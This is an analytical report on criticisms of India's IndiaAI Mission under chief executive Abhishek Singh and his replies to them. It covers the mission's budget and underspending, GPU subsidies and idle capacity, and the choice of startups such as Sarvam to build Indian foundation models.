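# Criticisms of the IndiaAI Mission under Abhishek Singh, and His Replies

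## The mission, its budget and the charge that it is too small

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore. A crore is ten million, so that is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the time. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission through a unit of the Digital India Corporation. The money is meant to subsidise computing for Indian companies and researchers, pay for Indian AI models and public datasets, and support students, startups and work on safety.

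Abhishek Singh, a career civil servant and an additional secretary at MeitY, was the mission's first chief executive. Business Today (2026) reported that the government moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs national examinations, by an order of 31 March 2026. The order came a month after the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, whose organisers had drawn criticism over logistics and security. The mission then had no announced head until 5 June, when, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), Saurabh Vijay became chief executive. Vijay also heads the authority that issues Aadhaar identity numbers.

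Critics made four main complaints about the mission in Singh's time: it had too little money, its GPUs (the chips on which most AI models are trained and run) were slow to reach users, it backed doubtful startups, and its safety institute was very small. This report covers the budget first because it limits everything else.

The mission divides its spending into seven areas, called pillars. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply to Parliament, lists the allocation for each.

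| Pillar | What it pays for | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI startups at all stages | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and teaching laboratories | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for health, farming, government and similar uses | 689.05 | 6.6% |
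| Datasets Platform | Public data prepared for AI | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Safety tools, guidelines and research | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

### Against the United States and China

Spread evenly over five years, the outlay comes to about Rs 2,070 crore a year, or $250 million. Critics often compare that with foreign totals that combine company and government money, and the gap looks quite different once the two are separated.

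The gap in private spending is enormous. The Secretariat's *Big Dreams, Small Budget*, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025, put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $1.16 billion in India. American spending has since risen far higher. The figure in the headline of TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley is spending $700 billion on AI* (2026) is about 560 times the mission's entire outlay. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* estimated that Meta alone had chips worth $32–52 billion, not counting the cost of power, cooling or land. ThePrint's *Modi’s high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June, put the cost of training one of the most advanced models at $100 million to $1 billion. A full year of the mission's money would pay for two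 such training runs at the lower price, or a quarter of one at the higher.

Public money is harder to compare, partly because people count private plans as public ones. The Secretariat's list of national efforts included a $500 billion American infrastructure plan, but private companies, led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, were to provide the money. Governments that have spent on this scale have mostly spent on chips. China has a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, and the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories. The proper Indian counterpart is the chip programme, which is separate from the AI mission. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reported a second phase worth 1.27 trillion rupees, or about $13 billion, which is twelve times the AI outlay and more than a quarter of the Chinese fund. By comparison,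 India's private AI investment in 2024 was about a hundredth of America's.

Indian AI can also draw on public money outside the mission. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) points to a research and innovation fund of Rs 1 lakh crore (one trillion rupees) over six years, which lends to and invests in companies in several fields, including AI. The government cut that fund's 2025-26 budget from Rs 20,000 crore to Rs 3,000 crore during the year, so its announced size is also a poor guide to the money available.

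Critics are right that the mission is too small, but most of the gap is a shortage of private capital, and no plausible Indian budget would close it.

In September 2025, *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that AI infrastructure firms and startups wanted the government to double the outlay, to subsidise more GPUs and bring in more companies. Some of them stood to gain, since they supply the computing that the mission subsidises. One industry source said that the government was willing to double the sum in stages, but a senior official said that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. Officials also pointed out that much of the existing outlay was unspent. Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* still presented a near-doubling as the government's plan.

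The February 2026 budget gave the mission Rs 1,000 crore for 2026-27, half of the Rs 2,000 crore budgeted a year earlier. Experts warned in TelecomLive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* that India would fall behind without larger and steadier public investment. Officials told the outlet that the cut was part of a deliberate strategy.

That explanation does not fit what MeitY told Parliament. MeitY had asked for Rs 2,000 crore again and got half. It explained that the finance ministry bases allocations partly on past spending, and the mission's had been very low.

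### The money the mission did not spend

Indian budget papers give three figures for each financial year, which runs from April to March. The budget estimate is the sum allotted before the year begins. The revised estimate is a correction made during the year. The actual is what the ministry has paid out. *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (March 2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes all three.

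| Rs crore | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY asked for | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | – |
| Actual | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | – |

The revised estimate of Rs 800 crore was a forecast, but much of the commentary treated it as money spent, including Outlook Business' *Where is Deep Tech in India's Budget?* and a critic quoted in Storyboard18's *India puts AI at the core of growth but execution risks loom* (2026). Three-quarters of the way through the year, the ministry had spent Rs 256.86 crore, or 32 per cent of the revised estimate and 13 per cent of the original budget.

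The other figure in circulation, Rs 379 crore, is for cash received by IndiaAI, the unit that carries out the mission. According to the website veda.ng, MeitY told the upper house of Parliament on 13 February 2026 that the unit had received Rs 400.94 crore in all by 9 February. About Rs 22 crore of that belonged to 2024-25, which leaves roughly Rs 379 crore for 2025-26. The committee's figure measures something different and stops almost six weeks earlier, so both can be right. Neither shows how much reached startups, universities or cloud companies, because MeitY's reply gave no spending by pillar. The final figure for the year should appear in the budget papers of February 2027.

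The ministry paid out Rs 276 crore for the whole mission from its approval to the end of 2025, so some larger spending figures cannot be cash payments. Singh said in September 2025 that the mission had used only Rs 1,000 crore so far, according to *Sector-driven model to guide India’s AI rules*, a summary by the logistics company Accuracy Shipping of his interview with the journalist Ojasvi Gupta. Takshashila Institution wrote that more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies had been "disbursed". Both figures probably include subsidies that the mission had approved but not yet paid.

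MeitY replied that the mission was young, that officials had spent its first phase setting up the institution, consulting and writing guidelines, and that the work had sped up in recent months. This is a fair defence for 2024-25, since in December 2024 the ministry had only just closed bidding for the computing contracts and was still consulting on how to fund startups and models. It is weaker for the following year, when MeitY as a whole had spent 64 per cent of its revised budget by the end of December, twice the mission's rate. Even the semiconductor programme had reached 67 per cent, despite delays that the ministry attributed to complicated legal agreements.

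The Standing Committee asked MeitY why spending was so low, and also called it "a matter of concern" that the ministry had failed to persuade the finance ministry to give it more money. The second problem followed from the first. *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending* (Das, 2026) reported that the finance ministry halved the mission's budget because the mission had not used the money it had.

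The delay also pushes much of the spending to the end. Even if the mission spent all of its revised estimate for 2025-26 and its budget for 2026-27, it would have spent only about Rs 1,820 crore by March 2027, three years in, and would have about Rs 8,550 crore left for the last two years. A larger outlay in 2025 would not have helped anyone waiting for a grant.

Singh explained the cut himself in early February 2026, telling Inc42 for *Inside India's Long AI Game* (2026) that he saw no funding problem. He said the new allocation was "around 25% more than what we spent" and that he had assurances of more if the mission used it up. The 25 per cent figure is correct only if the revised estimate of Rs 800 crore is treated as money spent, a mistake his critics also made. Inc42 reports the comparison as being with "FY25", when the mission spent Rs 19.24 crore. His point about the assurances is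 stronger. MeitY also told the committee that it would ask for additional funds later in the year, and a programme that had paid out Rs 257 crore in nine months was unlikely to run short with Rs 1,000 crore. But Singh was responding to the worry that the mission would run out of money, while its record raises the concern that it will not spend what it has.

### Computing before data

Another criticism concerns what the budget buys, rather than its size. The fullest version comes from the physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, a newspaper column of August 2026. He judges a subsidy by whether the thing it pays for would happen without it. He argues that the price of a given amount of computing falls every year because very large companies compete to lower it, and that this will continue whatever India does. A subsidy therefore buys a few years'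 head start, on chips that will be almost worthless in about eight years.

Sahdev argues that data in Indian languages is getting scarcer. He says that machine-written text is filling the web and making rare words and regional usage less common, that elderly speakers are dying with knowledge nobody wrote down, and that stricter privacy law is making data more expensive to collect. He would keep some computing subsidy but spend any additional money on paying people to record their languages, scanning court and land records, and settling who owns the data that public platforms generate.

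The allocations support his premise, since computing gets 23 rupees for every rupee that goes to the datasets platform. The Takshashila Institution also found that the other pillars seemed to get little attention in funding. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) had already said that India lacked data, talent and research.

Parts of Sahdev's argument are weaker. Private companies own the GPUs and the mission subsidises their use, so the loss when a chip ages falls first on the owner, but Sahdev writes as if the mission had bought them. The budget line for datasets also understates what the government spends on data. Teams building models under the mission get an additional 25 per cent of their computing costs for datasets, staff and similar expenses, and Bhashini, the government's language platform, is not part of the mission's budget. Falling prices for older capabilities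 are also not much help to a team trying to keep up with the best current models, which still cost a lot to train.

His point about time still holds. Chips will be cheaper in 2030, but nobody can record a speaker who has died by then. The underspending also makes the neglect harder to excuse, because more than 97 per cent of the outlay was unspent at the end of 2025 and the mission could have paid for both computing and data.

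### Singh's reply: seed money

Singh mainly replied that critics who called the budget too small were measuring the wrong thing. In the September 2025 interview, he presented the outlay as a starting point, meant to attract over $10 billion in private investment. He made the case more fully in an article before the February 2026 summit, calling public money "a catalyst rather than a substitute for private capital".

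Companies buy the GPUs. The mission pays the whole computing bill for teams building foundation models and part of it for teams building applications, so the companies can expect customers. Singh wrote that fourteen companies had built the national pool, and he expected their investment to exceed Rs 25,000 crore in a single year. That is more than five times what the mission set aside for computing over five years. On this view, comparing the outlay with the value of Meta's chips makes little sense, because the Indian government never meant to buy chips itself.

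It is a good argument for the design of the subsidy. How much investment the subsidy caused is another matter.

The best case is the GPU pool itself. Nineteen companies bid for the mission's contracts in 2024, so firms wanted the business. But Singh's Rs 25,000 crore is a forecast of total investment, and he did not separate the chips that companies bought for the mission from those they already had or would have bought for other customers. The mission had also paid out very little by then, so if it drew these firms in, it did so by promising subsidised demand, which works only as long as customers turn up. Even if all of it is counted, Rs 25,000 crore is less than $3 billion, under a third of the $10 billion he was aiming for.

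The largest investments have little visible connection with the mission. ThePrint reported that India announced more than $200 billion in AI infrastructure commitments around the summit, including $110 billion from Reliance Industries and tens of billions more from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies of that size do not need help paying for GPUs. They have other reasons to build in India, including a huge market and a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Singh more or less conceded this. In the September interview he named market opportunity as the real driver of investment, and he told Inc42 that he expected the tax exemption to bring in more.

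Sarvam, the best known of the startups in the mission, falls in between. It was raising about $300 million in mid-2026. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government's computing support would convert into a small shareholding. Public help came first and private money followed, as the theory predicts. But SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz and other large investors had turned the company down, so official backing alone was hardly enough to attract capital.

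Singh's other reply was that AI is not a race. In Swissnex's March 2026 interview, *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, he said that every country was building its own capabilities, that India was "a bit behind the US and China", and that with current policy support it could catch up with the best. He based this on India's engineering talent and its record of building digital services for very large populations. In line with this, he had proposed in his article to measure success by whether 100 million citizens used services built under the mission.

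Others have independently reached a similar view. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) noted that the February budget favoured practical uses over the most advanced models. The essay on Silicon Valley's $700 billion cited Japan's state-funded "Fifth Generation" computer project of 1982, which closed a decade later after losing out to the American personal computer. If wide use is the goal, a budget of $250 million a year is much easier to defend.

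But MeitY also told Parliament in December 2024 that the mission's vision was to make India "a global leader in artificial intelligence", and the mission's targets include models of more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). "Catch up" also implies a race, and "a bit behind" understates the gap, since by Bloomberg's count the United States has roughly a hundred times as many high-end GPUs as India.

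## Getting GPUs to the people who need them

The mission's users get GPUs only after a tender, an agreed price, an application and an approval. Delays in these steps help explain why the mission spent so little of its money.

### From tender to subsidy

On 16 August 2024 the mission invited cloud companies to offer GPUs for rent. Ten of the nineteen bidders met the technical requirements and offered 18,693 GPUs against a target of 10,000, according to MeitY's *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to Parliament dated 7 February.

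The lowest bid for each type of chip becomes the L1 rate, the price that every company supplying the chip must match or beat. Not every bidder did so at once. By 21 March 2025, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at these rates, about 4,200 fewer than in the original bids. A company that accepts the rate becomes an empanelled provider, approved to rent GPUs to the mission's users. New companies can apply every quarter.

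Users apply through an online portal, which opened on 6 March 2025. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) sets out the rules. Startups need government recognition and some experience in AI. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent record. Small firms and government bodies can apply too. All applicants submit supporting documents and a project proposal. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) get automatic approval once a month, and a committee reviews anything larger. That threshold is low, since a server with eight GPUs running nonstop uses 5,000 GPU-hours in 26 days.

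A successful applicant receives a set number of GPUs of a particular type, from a particular provider, for a fixed period. The work must also start by a set date, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, the portal's register of grants. The mission pays 40 per cent of the bill and the user pays the rest. According to veda.ng, this split applies to actual use, so the mission pays nothing for a GPU that nobody uses.

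Foundation-model teams are the exception, since the mission pays their whole bill. But Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* puts Sarvam's subsidy at Rs 98.68 crore, only 40 per cent of its Rs 246.71 crore bill. The government may be covering the rest in return for its planned shareholding.

The advertised price of about Rs 65 an hour is an average after the subsidy. The average bid in the first tender was Rs 115.85, or about Rs 69.50 after the 40 per cent subsidy. The minister announced a price of Rs 67 when the portal opened, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* gives an official average of Rs 65 by July 2025. That price implies that the average bid had fallen to about Rs 108.

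The chips that train large models cost more. PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a government release from May, lists the lowest bid for each type. An Nvidia H100 cost Rs 153 an hour, or Rs 92 after the subsidy. The newer B200 cost Rs 323, or Rs 194 after the subsidy.

These prices are still low. MeitY calculated that the first bids were 42 per cent below market rates on average, so with the subsidy a typical user pays about 35 per cent of the market price. But a small company may struggle to pay its share. An eight-GPU H100 server rented at the monthly rate costs about Rs 7.7 lakh a month (a lakh is 100,000), of which the user pays Rs 4.6 lakh, or roughly $5,000.

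### What the GPU figures count

Officials usually quote the number of GPUs onboarded, meaning offered under contract. IANS (2026) reported the official total of 38,231 on 25 March 2026. Earlier that month, Singh gave a figure of 62,000 for India as a whole, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*. The table lists these alongside the other counts.

| Date | GPUs | What the number counts | Source |
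|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 18,693 | Offered by the first ten qualified bidders | MeitY |
| 7 February 2025 | 14,461 | The part of that offer already in the bidders' data centres | MeitY |
| 21 March 2025 | 14,517 | Offered at the lowest-bid price | MeitY |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | Onboarded after two rounds of bidding | PIB |
| June 2025 | 17,300 | Installed | Outlook Business |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded | IANS |
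| March 2026 | 62,000 | In India, by Singh's account | Priyadarshini |

In June 2025 only about half of the onboarded GPUs were in a provider's data centre. Singh met the providers on 16 June to review progress. According to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, E2E Networks said it had all 1,256 of its GPUs ready on the first day, while Cyfuture had commissioned 80 of 1,184. Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed none, though CtrlS could show purchase orders. The mission had given the first group of providers until 7 August to install, so they were not in breach of contract.

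The delay affected even Sarvam. The government selected it in April 2025 and awarded it 4,096 H100s from Yotta Data Services. Two months later Yotta had installed 1,504 of them, a little over a third, and promised the rest by 10 July.

It is less clear what Singh's figure of 62,000 counts. He told Swissnex in the same month that the mission's model had produced almost 40,000 GPUs, so the larger number probably includes chips outside the mission. It is also close to the mission's expected total after its next expansion. In Outlook Business' *India Has Become the World's Third Biggest AI Ecosystem*, an interview from early 2026, Singh expected to add at least 20,000 GPUs to the existing 38,000.

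### Too few GPUs, and too many idle

On 5 February 2026 Raghav Chadha, then an Aam Aadmi Party member of the upper house, told Parliament that a shortage of GPUs was the main constraint on Indian AI, ahead of money and talent. *GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams* reported his view that a pool of about 34,000 GPUs was very small by world standards. Jitendra Singh, the science minister, described the subsidy and a new call for private projects in reply.

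Chadha was right about the scale, since Bloomberg's count gave the United States a hundredfold lead. Northeast Herald's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches AI Compute Portal, unveils plans for 27 AI labs* had made a more flattering comparison in March 2025, putting the first 18,693 GPUs at two-thirds of the computing power behind ChatGPT. But India's pool was for startups, universities and government bodies across the country, and many of those GPUs were not yet running.

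Model builders also complained of shortages. Founders of the selected startups told Inc42 in 2025 that GPU availability was still a major bottleneck. BharatGen, a government-funded group at IIT Bombay that plans a trillion-parameter model, had the largest award, 13,642 GPUs for a year. The group admitted that supply delays remained a challenge, according to Convergence Now's *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models*. By February 2026 BharatGen had received some GPUs from MeitY, according to Rediff's interview *This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One* (2026), which gave no number.

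In March 2026 the Economic Times reported the opposite problem. Users were working with only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal, according to TelecomLive's summary, *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, which attributed this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. veda.ng gives the newspaper's figures, which came from a letter the mission sent to its providers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418.

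By those figures, about 25,700 committed GPUs were not in use. The mission had never assigned roughly 20,500 of these, or four in five, either because the provider had not installed them or because no approved user was waiting. Users had been granted the other 5,200 but were not running them. If a shortage of cash was keeping GPUs idle, they would be in this second group. The mission often pointed out that it had far exceeded its target of 10,000 GPUs, but fewer than 10,000 were in use.

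Takshashila gave a higher figure in February, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs "in use", or 38 per cent. The letter gives the same share for GPUs assigned, so Takshashila may have been counting assigned GPUs as in use.

The letter also supports BharatGen's complaint. BharatGen was awarded 13,642 GPUs, more than the total the mission had assigned to all users. If the letter covered every user, BharatGen cannot have had its full allocation by then.

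Both complaints can be true because a model builder cannot simply use whatever GPUs are idle. Training a large model takes thousands of matching chips in one place for months, and the idle GPUs belonged to more than a dozen companies in different cities. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs all came from a single provider.

The type of chip may matter too. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that many of the GPUs were better suited to running finished models than to training advanced ones. His point is less convincing for the first round of bidding. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of the GPUs in that round were H100s or the similar H200s.

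Smaller users face other obstacles. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, complained in the same article as Subbarao that a seven-day cap on leases made it risky to adapt an existing model. The official price list includes terms of up to a year, so the cap presumably applies only to some users. Early-stage companies also usually get free credits from cloud companies that cover their first year, an investor told Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Even a good subsidy is not very attractive to companies with free computing, especially if they have to submit a project proposal to a committee to get it.

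The same article described a severe shortage in the open market in October 2026. Juspay, a large payments company, had the money but was waiting three to six months for GPUs. Companies like this want long-term capacity they control. Two weeks earlier, a senior official had told the same newspaper that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

Takshashila argues that the mission has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. Subsidised GPUs are limited, so somebody has to check who deserves them, which takes up users' time. It proposes vouchers that users could spend on any cloud service meeting common technical standards, provided they published the resulting models and data. Careful vetting makes sense when GPUs are scarce, but much less so when thousands have no user and most of the subsidy budget is unspent. The mission could at least have raised the 5,000-hour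 threshold.

### How little goes to ordinary projects

In August 2026 a minister told Parliament that the mission had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The 17,300 GPUs installed by June 2025 could supply about 152 million GPU-hours in a year, so the sanctioned total is about 6 per cent of their annual capacity.

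That result almost certainly leaves out the foundation-model builders, though it would be terrible if it covered everyone. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs for six months come to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. Its reported bill of Rs 246.71 crore fits this estimate, since it works out to about Rs 137 per GPU-hour, close to the agreed price of an H100. The minister's reply also listed the 20 model proposals separately.

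The figure therefore covers only what remains for everyone else. The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for almost seven months. That is useful for adapting an existing model but far too little to build a large one. In March 2026, IANS reported 190 approved projects. Government bodies had the most, with 78, followed by startups and small firms with a combined 76, and academics and researchers with 27.

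The subsidy money is even more concentrated. At the average bid, the mission's 40 per cent share of the cost of those 9.3 million hours would be about Rs 43 crore, while the total subsidy allocated, according to the portal's register, is about Rs 1,326 crore. Model builders must account for nearly all of the rest, and BharatGen's award alone was worth Rs 988 crore.

Some people think this is the right approach. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY India told Akshita Singh that the subsidised GPUs should go to a few deserving organisations, because scale matters so much in advanced AI. Subbarao would instead start with small grants for researchers, with very little paperwork, and give startups more as they showed results. In early 2026, the mission had enough unused GPUs to do both.

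### The providers' side

Low use also hurts the companies that bought the chips. They need several years to earn back the cost of a GPU, but the longest term on the May 2025 price list was twelve months. The agreed price is also low, because the lowest bid sets it for everyone.

MeitY changed the terms in October 2026, after Singh had left. Business Standard reported that providers had asked to sell their computing to customers worldwide at commercial rates, and that the government had agreed so that they would stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. In the latest round of bidding, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will also buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as users apply.

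This gives providers the long contracts they lacked, but it moves the risk to the taxpayer. Under the original design, an idle GPU cost the government almost nothing. If the state buys every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years, the 438 million GPU-hours would cost about Rs 5,000 crore at the earlier average price of Rs 115 per hour. That is more than the mission's entire computing budget. Users would pay back part of it only if there were enough of them.

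### Singh's replies

Singh usually defended the mission by comparing it with what existed before. He said in speeches that Indian developers had previously had access to only about 600 GPUs, too few to train foundation models. Even the 7,418 GPUs in use in March 2026 were about twelve times as many. The comparison is fair, and critics who look only at the unused share tend to leave it out.

He was also proud of leaving the buying to private companies, and told Swissnex that many countries at the February summit were interested in copying the model. His own figures support the approach. He estimated that 1,000 GPUs cost Rs 500–800 crore, so buying 38,000 would have cost between two and three times the mission's entire budget. By August 2026, MeitY had made an exception and ordered a computing system for a government data centre in Delhi.

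Singh also often cited the price, which he described as below a dollar an hour and lower than many prices abroad. This is true of the average, and an H100 is still cheap at a subsidised price of about a dollar. But the mission had not assigned most of the unused GPUs to anyone, so price was not what kept them idle.

Singh does not seem to have publicly answered the reports of idle GPUs. When Outlook Business asked him how startups would get affordable and timely access, he gave the number of GPUs available and the number on the way. In his March 2026 appearances, he talked about growth. He said that 62,000 GPUs had been "adequate for training the initial models", which is a modest claim given that Sarvam was awarded 4,096.

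He also said that India would need at least 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs once 100 to 200 million people were using AI services, or about one GPU for every thousand users. He expected private companies to supply some of these, with government incentives, and public money to pay for running AI in farming, schools and health care. This was the closest he came to a reply, since a country expecting such a steep rise in demand has reason to build early. By July the government was aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026). But Singh's forecast depended on people using services that mostly did not exist yet, and in October the government was still helping providers look for customers abroad.

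## The choice of startups to build Indian models

The mission set aside most of its computing subsidy for twelve teams building Indian foundation models. Critics questioned both whom it chose and how it treated the companies afterwards.

### How the mission chose

MeitY called for proposals in January 2025. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* notes that this was ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that startled the American industry. The call drew 67 proposals at first and 506 by the end of April, according to PIB. Singh later said that 43 of them were for large language models (LLMs), foundation models that work mainly with text.

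Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems* reports the criteria Singh gave applicants in an online question session. The mission would fund models according to the problem they addressed and how they approached it. A model could be large or small, but its builders had to train it on data that reflected India, and the project had to be sustainable. Foreign companies could join a consortium, but a winning consortium had to become a single Indian entity. Builders would keep the intellectual property. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products*, a review for the Indian think tank IMPRI, adds that expert committees looked at each team's research record and milestones.

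The mission picked Sarvam first, on 26 April 2025. Vivek Raghavan, who had helped build Aadhaar, and Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the language project AI4Bharat, had started the company in 2023. Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI followed on 30 May. Eight more teams joined in September, including BharatGen, the consultancies Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra, and the startups Avataar and ZenteiQ. In all, the mission chose about one in forty proposals.

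The first complaint arose because Sarvam was the only startup selected for the first month. The Ken's *Make India Competitive Again* objected that a programme meant to encourage competition had picked one winner, while shortlisted firms such as Gan AI and Soket waited to hear back. It also asked whether a company funded by foreign venture capital could build a sovereign model, meaning one built, hosted and governed within India. The later rounds mostly resolved the first objection. Singh's rules required the company to be Indian but allowed foreign funding, so they never addressed the second.

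The support is still very uneven. BharatGen's award makes up 45 per cent of the Rs 2,195 crore for the twelve teams. Sarvam's share is Rs 246.72 crore, or 11 per cent, according to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The smallest award Sachdeva lists is Rs 2.61 crore. Large models need far more computing than small ones, so some of this unevenness is unavoidable. But Sachdeva also worries that the process favoured established players, and outsiders cannot check this because the government has not published who applied.

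### Sarvam-M and the 23 downloads

On 23 May 2025, four weeks after its selection, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters. Sarvam built it from Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, by training that model further on material in ten Indian languages, a process called fine-tuning. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* reports Sarvam's claim that Sarvam-M matched or beat larger models from Meta and Google on multilingual tests. On English and general knowledge, it was about 1 per cent less accurate than Mistral Small.

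Deedy Das, a partner at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that Sarvam-M had only 23 downloads in two days. Dia, a model made by two Korean students, had about 200,000 in a month, and Das called the contrast "embarrassing". Other reports gave 334 downloads for Sarvam-M, probably because their writers checked the same counter later.

Downloads in the first two days are a poor measure, though, and Dia was an odd comparison because it generates expressive speech and has 1.6 billion parameters, so far more people can run it and have fun with it. Das's more serious point was that nobody was asking for a slightly better Indian-language model of this size. Puneet Pandey, whose company makes an astrology app and fine-tunes models itself, was harsher about the engineering. In *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (Agarwal, 2025), he said that hundreds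 of Indian companies could do what Sarvam did, and that a firm with its money and government connections should have built "a true model".

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, defended Sarvam, writing that instant success was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting impact. The investor Pratyush Chaudhury also defended it, telling critics to consider the scarcity of GPUs and of text in Indian languages. He said such text made up less than 0.01 per cent of large public datasets.

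Sarvam-M was almost certainly not the mission's model, though much of the argument assumed it was. The mission had commissioned a different and much larger model, which Sarvam had promised to build from scratch. In its release of 30 May, the government listed Sarvam-M as an earlier launch by the company and did not claim to have paid for it. Mission funding is also unlikely because Yotta was still installing most of Sarvam's subsidised GPUs in mid-June. Das's criticism was therefore a fair comment on the company that Singh's office had picked, but not on anything the mission had bought.

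### The larger models and the charge of copying DeepSeek

At the February 2026 summit, ten months after its selection, Sarvam presented the models the mission had paid for, which had 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. In April 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had promised a 70-billion-parameter model that could "compete with some of the best in the world", according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months*. A month later the official target was 120 billion. Kumar told Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* that the core group building the language models was only about 15 people.

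Within hours of the launch, critics on X had opened the larger model's configuration file, which lists its design settings, and called the model a scaled-down clone of DeepSeek. One widely shared post quoted ChatGPT's description of the file as a "Mini DeepSeek-V2 style model". Rao (2026) concedes in a sympathetic opinion piece, *Is Sarvam A DeepSeek Clone?*, that the designs are alike. Sarvam has acknowledged borrowing two features from DeepSeek-V3, and Nvidia confirmed this on its technical blog.

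One is the mixture of experts. The model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which makes a large model cheaper to run. The idea predates DeepSeek and goes back to a 1991 paper. The other is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed. As a language model generates text, it keeps a record of all the earlier text to refer back to. Multi-head latent attention compresses that record, so the model needs less memory for long documents.

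Using a published design is different from using someone else's trained model. A design specifies how the parts of a network connect, but the builders must still train the network, which accounts for most of the cost. Sarvam-M began with parameters that Mistral had already trained. Sarvam says it trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

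Sarvam also wrote its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that a model processes one by one. According to Rao, ordinary multilingual models need four to eight tokens for a word in Hindi or Bengali, while Sarvam's needs about one and a half to two. This makes Indian languages several times cheaper to process. A mere copy of DeepSeek would not have this advantage.

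The charge therefore holds only for the design. Nobody can tell from a configuration file where the parameter values or the training data came from, so the critics had no evidence that Sarvam had copied either. Kumar replied that his team admired DeepSeek, had learned from its research, and had got its own results with a small team and a smaller model. The similarity is evidence against any suggestion that the mission had produced a new kind of model, but Singh's criteria did not require one.

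### Das changes his mind, and investors hesitate

On 7 February 2026, Das wrote, "I was wrong about Sarvam." Indian Startup News (2026) reports that he now thought Sarvam had the best Indian-language models for text-to-speech, speech-to-text, and reading printed or handwritten documents. He also praised the low prices.

Vaishnaw replied the next day that "our sovereign model strategy is delivering results" and that even the most critical reviewers were praising Sarvam's model. This was an overstatement, because Das wrote more than a week before the summit and was not judging the two large language models at the centre of Sarvam's government project. Das also said he knew nothing about the business.

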